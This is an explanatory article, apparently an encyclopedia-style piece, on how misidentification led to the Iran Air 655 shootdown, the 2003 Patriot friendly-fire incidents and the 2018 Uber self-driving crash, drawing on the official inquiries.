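# Misidentification disasters in automated engagement systems: Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Uber crash of 2018

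## How automated engagement and braking systems decide to act

Automated engagement systems are weapons, mostly air defences, in which computers find and follow objects, help to sort them into friends and enemies, and in some settings fire without waiting for a person. Automated braking systems in cars find objects on or near the road, sort them, and apply the brakes when a collision looks likely. Both act on identifications that can be wrong. Discussions of this danger often cite the shootdown of Iran Air 655 in 1988, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Uber crash of 2018.

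On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The ship carried Aegis, a US Navy combat system that links radar, computers and missiles, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About 290 people died, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

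In the opening weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot surface-to-air missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that a Patriot crew mistook a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait for an Iraqi missile in the early hours of 23 March. Both men aboard died. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

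On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

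There are four main explanations of these disasters: that operators erred where the machines would have done better, that the rules for acting were sound but the classification was wrong, that people were given a supervisory task they could not do, and that commanders and companies created the conditions for failure.

### From detection to action

A sensor detects something. Software joins successive detections of the same object into a track, a running record of its position, speed and, for aircraft, altitude. Then software or a person gives the track a classification, such as fighter, missile, bicycle or unknown. A rule links the classification to a response, and a missile launches or the brakes come on.

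The crew of the Vincennes went through these steps with another aircraft the same morning, without firing. They were tracking an Iranian P-3, a maritime patrol plane, a little over 60 nautical miles to the west. The track showed the plane heading towards the ship at 270 knots. The crew classified it as Iranian and military and challenged it by radio. The pilot answered that he was on a search mission and would stay away.

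Before driving software can apply a rule to an object it has classified, it also has to predict where the object will be a few seconds later. Uber's system detected objects with a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. If the software classified an object in the next lane as a vehicle, it assigned the object the goal of continuing along that lane with the traffic. It then combined that goal with the object's recorded movements to predict a path. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed speed or steering. A wrong label could therefore produce a wrong prediction even when the sensors had measured the object's position correctly.

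A designer or commander also has to decide in advance how to treat unidentified objects. On the Vincennes, an unknown object near the cruiser counted as a danger until someone cleared it. An operator labelled the track that became Flight 655 "unknown-assumed enemy" as it left the Iranian coast. Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the inquiry that the captain would have had to treat the aircraft the same way under that label as under the label F-14. Uber's software put unknown objects in a class called "other", assumed they were stationary, and disregarded them as obstacles unless they lay directly in the car's path.

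### Asking an aircraft who it is

Radar gives an aircraft's position and movement but not its nationality or purpose. Air defences use identification friend or foe (IFF) to help determine these. An IFF system sends the aircraft a radio signal, and the aircraft's transponder sends back a coded reply, which crews call "squawking". The signal can be sent in several numbered modes, and the reply in each mode carries a code. Flight 655, for instance, squawked code 6760 in Mode III, as the control tower had instructed.

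In the US Navy's 1988 scheme for identification friend or foe (IFF), only military aircraft used Modes I, II and IV. Airliners use Mode III with air traffic control, but military aircraft can also reply in it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Vincennes inquiry, called it the least reliable mode for that reason. Later documents use Arabic numerals for the modes. Mode 1 is unencrypted, and all coalition aircraft over Iraq used it in 2003. Mode 4 is encrypted, which makes a valid reply hard to fake.

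IFF is much better at confirming friends than at identifying enemies. A valid Mode 4 reply nearly proves that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply could mean an enemy, an airliner, which has no Mode 4, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Tornado shot down in 2003 probably had a broken transponder. The British board of inquiry concluded that its IFF had a fault unknown to its crew.

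A Mode III reply does little to identify an aircraft. Fogarty found that Iranian military aircraft had squawked in Modes I, II and III and had sometimes flown along airline routes, and that airliners had changed their modes and codes while crossing the Gulf. He concluded that IFF codes alone were not enough to decide whether to engage.

### Permission to fire

Rules of engagement are the orders that set out when a unit may fire. Censors removed most of the Vincennes's rules from the published inquiry, but it still states that the captain's primary responsibility was to defend his ship against attack or the threat of imminent attack. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules emphasising that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Patriot crews in 2003 had self-defence rules for anti-radiation missiles, which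 home in on radar emissions and so threaten the battery itself. Once a crew took a track to be such a missile, the rules let them fire at it, but did little to make them check that the identification was correct. The British board judged that the rules were not "robust enough" to protect a misidentified friendly aircraft.

Weapons also differ in whether a person must act before they fire. Will Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, had to turn a key before the ship could launch its missiles. Other weapons, such as the Patriot in its automatic mode, fire unless someone stops them.

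The Pentagon has since built its policy around this difference. Its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose targets and fire on them "without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can halt. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. People outside the Pentagon more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches the first phrase roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to supervised ones. In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive within 90 days.

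The US Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but there is no agreed definition of "appropriate". The policy does not require a human in the loop, as Michael Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The main argument for letting a weapon fire unless a person stops it is that there may be too little time to wait for approval. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend manned bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for slower methods. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Captain Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing of a possible threat, and a gun battle with Iranian boats took up most of that time.

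The same hardware can fall into either category, depending on restrictions that people choose and can lift. Just Security gives the example of the Altius attack drone, which its maker has marketed as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, although its operators reportedly had to approve each strike.

Uber's car combined the two arrangements. In ordinary traffic it drove itself unless the operator took over. If its permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, and the operator had to do any hard braking.

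### Two ways to be wrong

A false engagement is firing on something that is not a threat. A missed threat is failing to act against a real threat or hazard. The shootdowns of 1988 and 2003 were false engagements, while the Tempe crash was a missed hazard. A car can also make the opposite mistake by braking hard for nothing, which is dangerous when there is traffic behind it.

Reducing one error usually raises the other, because threats and harmless objects look alike on the measurements available. The Vincennes inquiry recorded speeds that show the problem:

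| Aircraft | Activity | Speed in knots |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | climbing | 350–370 |
| Airbus | cruising | 450–460 |
| Iranian F-14 | climbing to its patrol station | 250 |
| Iranian F-14 | on patrol | 350–400 |
| Iranian F-14 | intercepting another aircraft | 500–550 |

A crew that had only speed to go on could not set a threshold that separates F-14s from airliners. If they treated everything above 480 knots as a fighter, they would spare the airliners but miss every F-14 that was climbing or on patrol. Lowering the threshold to 340 knots would catch the patrolling F-14s, but also the Airbuses. Flight 655 was flying at about 380 knots when the missiles reached it, which fits an F-14 on patrol and is only slightly fast for a climbing Airbus. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common real threats are among the objects a system meets.

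Real crews combine many clues, but designers face the same trade-off when they set a system's criteria. The British board called the criteria in the Patriot's computer "very broad" because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board wanted criteria based on the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria would have protected friendly aircraft better but might have let an unexpected type of missile through.

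Uber's engineers, by contrast, worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres, so they added a delay called action suppression. For one second after detecting an emergency, the software withheld braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 20 metres in that second.

Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. Fogarty considered visual identification the only positive way to tell an airliner from a hostile aircraft, but the United States did not have enough aircraft in the region to provide it continuously. More time can also help. The British board judged that if the Patriot crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been the wrong choice if the track had been a real missile, and the crew could not tell whether it was.

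### What "behaved as designed" can mean

People often say that the machinery in these disasters worked as designed. That can mean three different things, and it can be true of a system in one sense but false in another.

"Performed as designed" can mean that a system met its specification, which is what Crowe meant when he wrote it of Aegis in 1988. The sensor data were accurate, and he added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. His finding may be right and still not explain why the crew identified the aircraft as an F-14, since a specification covers only what somebody thought to put in it. The NTSB found that the design of Uber's system did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians, so its failure to recognise one was arguably not a malfunction in this sense.

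The phrase can also mean that the system, or the people running it, followed the correct rule for the label they had. The Tornado's flight profile matched the programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile, no IFF reply came back, and the crew followed their rules for such missiles. On the Vincennes, people rather than software labeled the aircraft an F-14, and Fogarty judged that the engagement was within the rules, given the information presented to the captain. It therefore matters whether the phrase refers to the system's compliance or the people's.

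In the most demanding sense, a system worked as designed if it did what its designers would have wanted had they foreseen the situation. None of the systems in the three disasters passes this test, though the test is hard to apply because designers choose a policy for thousands of encounters and may knowingly accept that it will go badly in a few of them. Uber's engineers, for example, included the one-second delay on purpose. When the NTSB wrote that the car did not engage emergency braking "in accordance with its design", it was describing the specification and the rule. The engineers' wishes are harder to establish from the record, but a change Uber made after the crash is some evidence of them. It changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only soften the impact.

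## Iran Air 655: what the cruiser's computers recorded and what its crew believed

The two bodies of evidence about the last flight of Iran Air 655 contradict each other. The first is a set of tapes from the Vincennes, which recorded, second by second, the ship's radar and computer data on each aircraft and most of the buttons that operators pressed. A Navy laboratory in Virginia copied and read the tapes with almost no loss of data. The second body of evidence is what the men in the combat information center, the darkened room from which the captain commanded the ship in combat, told investigators from 6 July onwards. Nobody had recorded their talk on the ship's internal voice circuits, as Dotterway noted in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), a master's thesis that draws on interviews with Captain Rogers. The laboratory also could not recover what Rogers and the two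 officers beside him did at their consoles.

### From detection to impact

The radar picked up the Airbus at 10:17 Iranian time, just after take-off, 47 nautical miles to the north-northeast. The main system read only its civil code, 6760, and read it correctly. Within a minute the track had the label "unknown-assumed enemy", and some of the crew already thought they heard talk of a fighter. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer at one of the air-tracking consoles, remembered hearing "possible F-4". The air-warfare adviser, an officer who sat beside the captain, remembered hearing "F-14".

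At 10:18 the identification supervisor looked through the airline timetable at his console. It listed Flight 655 as leaving at 9:50. The aircraft on his screen had taken off 27 minutes later than that, so he concluded that it was something else. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a short history for the Navy, attributes the mistake to the delay, the dim light and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai. The conclusion was still odd, because Bandar Abbas had no other civil departure until 12:40, which left a late Flight 655 as the only candidate in the timetable. The Islamic Republic of Iran's *Memorial* (1990), its written case to the International Court of Justice, adds that 9:50 was the time for leaving the gate and that take-off was usually ten or fifteen minutes later.

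At 10:20 the identification supervisor announced that the aircraft had answered in the military Mode II and was possibly an F-14. Another operator attached the tag "F-14" to the track on the large screens in front of the captain. The air-warfare adviser then told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American task force from Bahrain, that an Iranian F-14 was coming in. A minute later, when the aircraft was 28 miles away, the adviser told Less that the cruiser would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed, but told him to warn the aircraft first. Less had no live data link to the cruiser and could not check what he heard.

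One officer on the Vincennes saw that the aircraft's altitude was slowly rising, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", Navy shorthand for a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard, but nobody pursued the point.

Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. His adviser asked to engage, but Rogers wanted confirmation from the radar emissions that a fighter might give off, and the ship had detected none. He approved pointing a fire-control radar at the aircraft, which would set off the warning receiver in a military jet but have no effect on an airliner. According to Senate testimony that Dotterway cites, a mistake at the console kept the radar from illuminating the aircraft until the moment of engagement. Yet the aircraft had seemed to veer towards the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery after Rogers ordered the illumination, and one officer counted this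 as a hostile sign.

When the aircraft was within 15 miles, Rogers heard that it was losing altitude and gaining speed. He gave the order to fire at about 10:24:05. The first missile left the ship when the Airbus was ten miles away and hit it at eight miles. By then the Airbus, which had not descended at any point, had climbed to 13,500 feet, 500 feet short of its assigned altitude.

The table sets the recorded data in Rear Admiral Fogarty's timeline against what members of the crew remembered.

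| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Recorded speed (knots) | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 | a Mode III reply |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | a Mode II reply, at 9,000 feet |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | 350 | 8,000 to 9,000 feet; one man recalled a descent |
| 10:22 | 25 | 8,400 | not given | 12,000 feet |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | 360 | 9,000 to 10,500 feet; some recalled a descent |
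| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 | 371–382 | 11,000 feet; 7,700 feet; 7,800 feet at 450 knots |
| 10:24 | 12 | 12,370 | 380 | 7,800 feet at 445 knots, descending |
| 10:24 | 10 (launch) | 12,950 | 385 | 6,000 to 10,000 feet |
| 10:24 | 8 (hit) | 13,500 | 383 | 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

The memories in the last column may not be independent. Several men gave an altitude of 7,800 feet, and two gave the Mode III code as 6675, which the main system never held for this aircraft. Both figures also appear in a message the ship sent on the evening of 3 July, days before the interviews began. The crew may have been repeating a version they had already settled on together.

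The radio warnings are better evidence because they date from the event itself. As the aircraft approached, men on the Vincennes sent it warnings that gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Those figures matched what the ship's computers recorded. HMS Beaver, a British warship about 75 miles away, recorded the warnings on the civil distress frequency and gave the recordings to the inquiry. So at least until the aircraft was 20 miles away, some people in the room were reading its altitude correctly and saying it aloud.

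Fogarty also described the aircraft as closing on a constant bearing, the sign of a collision course, but his own timeline does not quite support this. The bearing was 25 degrees when the aircraft was 34 miles away, 18 degrees at 16 miles, 10 degrees at launch and 1 degree at impact. The change was probably hard to notice during a gun battle, with the ship turning hard. On its recorded course the airliner would have passed roughly four miles west of the cruiser. An armed aircraft could still have been a threat at that distance, since Iran had Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles.

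At 10:49 the ship reported that it had shot down an F-14. Admiral Crowe's first public account closely followed the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he described an aircraft outside its normal air corridor, diving between 9,000 and 7,000 feet at more than 500 miles per hour, with electronic signs of an F-14. Fogarty found that all of these details were wrong. The airliner was a little over three miles from the centreline of an airway that extended ten miles to either side.

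### How the airliner acquired a fighter's code

The Aegis computers kept the correct civil code attached to the airliner's track throughout. The system did not mistake the airliner for an F-14, although a common account of the disaster says it did. Operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one using the ship's radar.

The crew's F-14 report began with a second, simpler device, the remote control indicator. The main system matched each IFF reply to a track. The indicator showed the identification supervisor replies from a chosen band of distance, called the range gate, but did not always connect them with a particular track. The operator could select an aircraft on his console, which the crew called "hooking" it, but he still had to move the gate by hand to follow the aircraft.

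The tapes show that the supervisor hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds, while it flew six or seven miles towards the ship. The IFF gate stayed near the airfield, which the Iranian air force shared with the airlines, so his readout would show replies from that area instead of from the airliner's new position. If a military aircraft on the ground there had its transponder on, its reply could appear on the readout as though it belonged to the aircraft he had selected.

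A ship more than 40 miles away would not normally receive a signal from an aircraft on the ground, because the curve of the earth would block it. That morning signals travelled further than usual because a layer of air reaching up to about 485 feet bent radio waves back towards the sea and guided them along the surface, an effect called ducting. The Joint Electronic Warfare Center in Texas worked this out from the ship's weather readings, and the recorded radar data were consistent with this.

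A Mode II reply with code 1100 appeared. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code, so the supervisor announced a possible F-14. The airliner is very unlikely to have sent the reply, because Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment.

This is a reconstruction, and nobody identified the aircraft that replied. Fogarty wrote only that an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport on the ground could have done so. General George Crist, who then headed US Central Command and endorsed the report, called the explanation plausible but said the source could not be verified. Cox says it was most likely an F-14. The accounts also differ on timing. Fogarty's analysis puts the error in the 90 seconds or so after take-off, whereas the supervisor remembered the reading three or four minutes before the engagement, and another operator remembered one at 20 miles. Even so, the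 range-gate explanation accounts for the main puzzle of how several men could see a military code on their readouts when the main system had none.

Fogarty mentioned another possible source of confusion, a second Iranian aircraft that took off at almost the moment the missiles left the ship. Dotterway identifies it as a C-130. It was transmitting Mode I, code 11, which looks a little like Mode II, code 1100. This signal might have confused people's memories afterwards, but it cannot explain a report made about four minutes earlier.

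The crew had a chance to catch the error. After the Mode II report, the tactical information coordinator challenged the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. He and the identification supervisor still became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14.

Iran denied that the crew of the Vincennes had misidentified the airliner. It argued that the crew must have been able to tell aircraft types apart, because they had addressed the Iranian P-3 patrol plane by its type when it was not transmitting any IFF code. This does not follow, because the crew had been monitoring the P-3 on a routine patrol and could have recognised it from its behaviour or from earlier information. Iran also argued that the console readings were simple numbers and difficult to misread, which is harder to dismiss, especially for altitude.

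### Why the crew reported a descent

The computers showed the airliner climbing all the way. Crowe called the misreading of its altitude "by far the most puzzling mistake" in the affair. Investigators and later writers have offered three explanations, more than one of which could be true.

The best-known explanation is scenario fulfilment, the unconscious distortion of incoming data to fit what a person already expects. When the testimony did not match the tapes, Fogarty asked the Navy's Medical Corps for help, and a psychiatrist and a physiologist came to Bahrain after the formal hearings had closed. He drew heavily on their advice. In Fogarty's account, the Mode II report convinced the tactical information coordinator that he was watching an F-14 on its way to attack, and he then appears to have distorted later information to fit that belief. The coordinator also thought the officer in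 charge of the air-warfare consoles was inexperienced and weak, so he took on a leading role, and everyone accepted his reports. He testified that he spoke at every opening on the voice circuit because he feared the gun battle was distracting the captain. According to Crist, he was yelling by the end.

This explains why a man might believe the aircraft was diving and why others might not question him, but not where the particular numbers came from. The diagnosis was also made after the fact, and it is flexible, because almost any error that overstated the threat would fit it. The doctors themselves were cautious, writing in the passage Crist quotes that the concept "could seem" to apply.

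Fogarty also suggested that listeners might have mistaken range for altitude, or that the coordinator might have read the wrong line of his own display. From about 15 miles in, the coordinator was calling out the range whenever the circuit was free. If he gave only a number, "eleven", "ten" and "nine" would have sounded like an aircraft descending from 11,000 feet to 9,000.

Some details in the testimony support this. Crist describes the reports as giving a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate someone would get by reading miles as thousands of feet. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away. But mishearing alone can't explain the error, because he testified that he had reported a falling altitude. He must have misread the display, or come to believe what he thought he was seeing. The suggestion also doesn't account for the men who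 remembered 7,800 feet. Fogarty had a separate explanation for one of them, which was that the airliner did pass through 7,800 feet as it fell to the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

The last explanation concerns track numbers. Warships in the area shared their radar pictures over a data link called Link 11, on which each track had a four-digit number. Each ship assigned numbers from its own block. The Vincennes gave the airliner the number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, which had detected it at nearly the same time, entered it as 4131, a number outside the frigate's block. Aegis automatically matched the two tracks as the same aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting anyone.

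According to Rogers, whose version Dotterway reports, the destroyer USS Spruance then happened to give the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. Another ship, HMS Manchester, brought that track into the link the Vincennes was using. At about the 20-mile point Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Somebody typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and so got data for the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

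Fogarty concluded that no track crossover had occurred on Link 11, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 during the period in question. That does not address Rogers's claim, which was that 4474 had belonged to two aircraft one after the other. Fogarty's timeline supports part of that claim. At 10:22 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, and the system showed an aircraft 110 miles to the southeast, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Forty seconds later the track dropped out of the system.

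The sources do not conflict on the reuse of the number, but they differ on its consequences. Fogarty's published report does not mention the captain's question. The account of that exchange rests on Rogers's own recollection, which he gave to Dotterway some years later, and he had an obvious interest in the matter. Cox presents the exchange as fact and gives a speed of 450 knots. He also says that the computer reassigned the number to the American jet, whereas Rogers attributed this to the Spruance. Cox lists Fogarty's report and a 2012 history of the American conflict with Iran as his sources, so his account adds no new testimony.

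Dotterway went further and claimed that many of the false readings came from the A-6. She compared 18 altitudes that crew members had recalled with the recorded data. Some closely matched the climbing airliner, and she argued that the others traced a second aircraft coming down. When she removed the altitudes that matched the airliner and two that seemed out of place, the rest lay close to a straight line.

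This is a weak statistical argument, because removing the readings that show a climb will tend to leave readings that show a descent, whatever their cause. The specific figures are more persuasive. Two men recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots, but track 4474 was doing 448. The altitude that one operator recalled, 12,000 feet at 25 miles, was 3,600 feet too high for the airliner but within 100 feet of track 4474's altitude in the same minute. He also said he had reported a falling altitude over a voice circuit without giving a track number.

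The track-number mix-up could well have started the idea at 10:22 that the aircraft was fast and descending, but it explains much less about the final minute. The published timeline, from which censors cut many entries, shows only one five-second look at track 4474, and the system had dropped that track by the time most of the low readings supposedly occurred. An operator who looked at the full display would also have seen that that aircraft was 110 miles away. So the later reports need another explanation, such as a confusion of range with altitude, made easier by what the crew already believed. Rogers told Dotterway that the track number was only part of the explanation.

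It is also uncertain how much the reports of descent mattered. Crowe estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report and the decision to fire, and he doubted that the error was decisive. Crist thought that the last report, of an aircraft diving straight at the ship, "may have been pivotal". Rogers testified that it was one piece of information among many.

### What USS Sides made of the same aircraft

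USS Sides, a frigate without Aegis about 18 miles from the Vincennes, detected the airliner at 10:18, at a range of about 32 miles. Its tactical action officer ordered a fire-control radar onto the aircraft almost at once, but the aircraft did not react.

After the Vincennes reported an F-14, two men on the Sides saw the track at about 7,000 feet with a civil code and decided it was a "Haj flight", the crews' name for the regular Iran Air service. They said they told the tactical action officer, but he did not remember hearing it. An observer described growing excitement and yelling in the room about a commercial aircraft.

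The captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, also judged the aircraft to be no threat. Fogarty records that he based this on how close it would come to his ship, the F-14's weak capability against ships, the absence of radar emissions, and precedent. Carlson noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the P-3. Cox writes that Carlson took the aircraft for a civilian airliner, but Fogarty's account supports only the narrower claim that he judged it no threat. At least one of his reasons, the F-14's weak capability against ships, would have held even if the aircraft had been a fighter. On Fogarty's evidence, Carlson may have reached the right decision without being sure what the aircraft was.

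Neither Carlson nor his crew told the Vincennes. Cox says Carlson assumed that the cruiser's better radar was giving its captain, Rogers, a better picture than his own. The radar was better, but Rogers was relying on what people told him about the aircraft, and his attention was on the gunboats.

The comparison is imperfect because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the airliner was flying past it, not towards it. Carlson could risk a mistake that Rogers, with the aircraft closing at about six miles a minute, thought he could not. Still, people on the Sides, with less capable equipment, could see the aircraft's code, its climb and its lack of emissions at the time, and some of them drew the right conclusion.

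### The international investigation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil air transport, ran its own inquiry and reported in November 1988. It agreed with Fogarty about the flight itself. Iran's written case quotes ICAO's finding that Aegis had recorded "a normal climb profile of an Airbus A300".

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Iran complained that ICAO had taken much of its material from the American report without being able to corroborate it, and searchers never found the airliner's flight recorder. Iran was a party to a lawsuit and had reasons to make this complaint, but it is plausible because the detailed radar data came from the Vincennes's own tapes. Better corroboration comes from the crew of the Sides, who testified to the same Mode III code and the same climb.

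The two inquiries differ more over the radio warnings. Fogarty found that the Vincennes had transmitted them and that other ships had heard them. He thought the pilot, busy with his climb and with air traffic control, was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency. Crowe went further and called the aircraft's failure to monitor that frequency and respond "significantly negligent". ICAO's investigators considered how a pilot could have understood the warnings. Only one request for identification was specifically coded for this aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing*. It was probably the last warning, sent by the Sides, because Fogarty's timeline shows that this one quoted the code 6760. The others addressed an "unknown aircraft" or an "Iranian fighter" by its course, speed and position, so a pilot who heard them might reasonably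 have thought they were meant for someone else. Fogarty himself called the task force's standard warnings ambiguous.

Many of the warnings could not have reached the airliner, because the ship sent them on a military frequency that civil aircraft do not receive. Fogarty's summary lists five warnings on the military channel and four on the civil one, while Cox lists seven and three.

ICAO found no fault in the flight crew's licences or qualifications and no indication that they were unfit, according to *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989). It also found that American warships had not coordinated with the civil air traffic centres in the Gulf. In March 1989 its governing council adopted a resolution, reprinted in ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), deploring the "errors in identification" that had led to the airliner's accidental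 destruction. Iran had asked the council to condemn the United States, but it did not.

Accounts also differ on how well the cruiser's crew could monitor civilian radio. Fogarty wrote that American ships had too few radios of the right kind to listen to air traffic control and the civil distress frequency at once. The Los Angeles Times reported a stronger finding by ICAO, that the Vincennes crew had no means of hearing the airliner's conversations with controllers, which would have identified the plane. According to Iran's written case, the pilot made his last routine call eleven seconds before the launch.

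## The Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the software mislabeled the aircraft, whereas on the Vincennes people mislabeled an airliner whose code the computers had recorded correctly. A Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Later, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi ballistic missile while a US Navy F/A-18 was flying home through the same area. The three incidents happened in different ways, though writers often treat them as one recurring fault, and a repair that would have saved the Tornado might not have saved the F/A-18.

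According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), a Patriot battery has launchers, a radar and a control station with a crew. Computers work out each object's altitude, speed and course, classify it, and show it to the crew as an icon. The system has an automatic mode and a semi-automatic mode. In the semi-automatic mode, nothing launches until an operator authorises it. John Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that ballistic missiles leave too little time for the semi-automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years and led its study of operators' performance after the shootdowns.

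Patriot batteries were sent to Iraq to stop short-range ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, although they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. So neither crew set out to shoot down an aeroplane. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

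The nine missiles and two aircraft make eleven engagements. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software and military accidents, gives a total of twelve, three of them friendly-fire incidents. That count appears to include the F-16, although no Patriot fired at it.

### The Tornado that matched a missile's flight profile

Two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main was flying the second, ZG710, with Flight Lieutenant David Williams as his navigator. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's IFF before the engines started, and on the way home the two men noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions before Main began his descent.

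McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, gives a timeline of the Tornado's movements and the battery's actions. In that timeline, the battery detected the Tornado when it re-entered Kuwaiti airspace, but the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile only when it began to descend. The radar had already been following the aircraft, and only its path had changed.

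The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when an icon on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no reply, and fired. The missile, a PAC-2 (the older Patriot type, which explodes near its target), destroyed the Tornado at 17,938 feet at 2:48 a.m. local time, before either man aboard had begun to eject.

A person made the decision to fire. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre states that the battery was in a mode that required human approval for each engagement. That fits the British account, in which the crew launched the missile. The board gives one minute for the decision, while The Cove, an Australian Army professional development website, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, without citing a source. Both figures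 could be right, since the missile needed time to fly and the crew may not have spent the whole interval deciding.

### What the RAF board found

The Royal Air Force held a board of inquiry while the US Army conducted its own investigations. The board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's published summary lists eight contributory factors without ranking them. Five concern the Patriot: the criteria for classifying a missile, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three are the Tornado's own IFF, the routing and control of aircraft, and the instructions given to aircrew.

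The board objected that Patriot's criteria for classifying hostile missiles were too broad. Those criteria included a track's flight profile and the absence of an IFF reply, among other characteristics. An unanswered IFF challenge from the crew was therefore not independent confirmation of the software's classification, which already relied partly on the lack of a reply.

Automated identification, IFF and the human operator all failed in the Tornado shootdown, and they were not very independent of one another, although CNAS describes them as "separate, independent systems". The software treated a missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile, and the operator relied on the software. When the Tornado's transponder failed, it therefore removed much of the protection that the software and the operator might have offered.

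The board was most definite about the transponder, judging that a Mode 4 reply from ZG710 would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working throughout. The board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any interrogation during the mission, so the fault may have been present for hours. A British missile unit at the base regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, but it did not report ZG710 or log a fault.

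The most likely cause was a power supply failure. The board found that some such failures might not trigger a cockpit warning, which would explain why the crew, who had checked their switches, did not know that friendly air defences could not identify them as friendly. It ruled out external damage and concluded that Williams had not turned the equipment off, accidentally or deliberately.

The battery could also have challenged the Tornado in the unencrypted Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board concluded that this had made the accident more likely. It is hard to tell how much more likely, because if the power supply to the aircraft's IFF had failed, the transponder might not have answered in Mode 1 either. The published summary does not resolve whether it could have.

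The battery may have lacked the codes because it was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links. The board described the battery as "operating autonomously", meaning that the crew was working on its own, not that the system was firing automatically.

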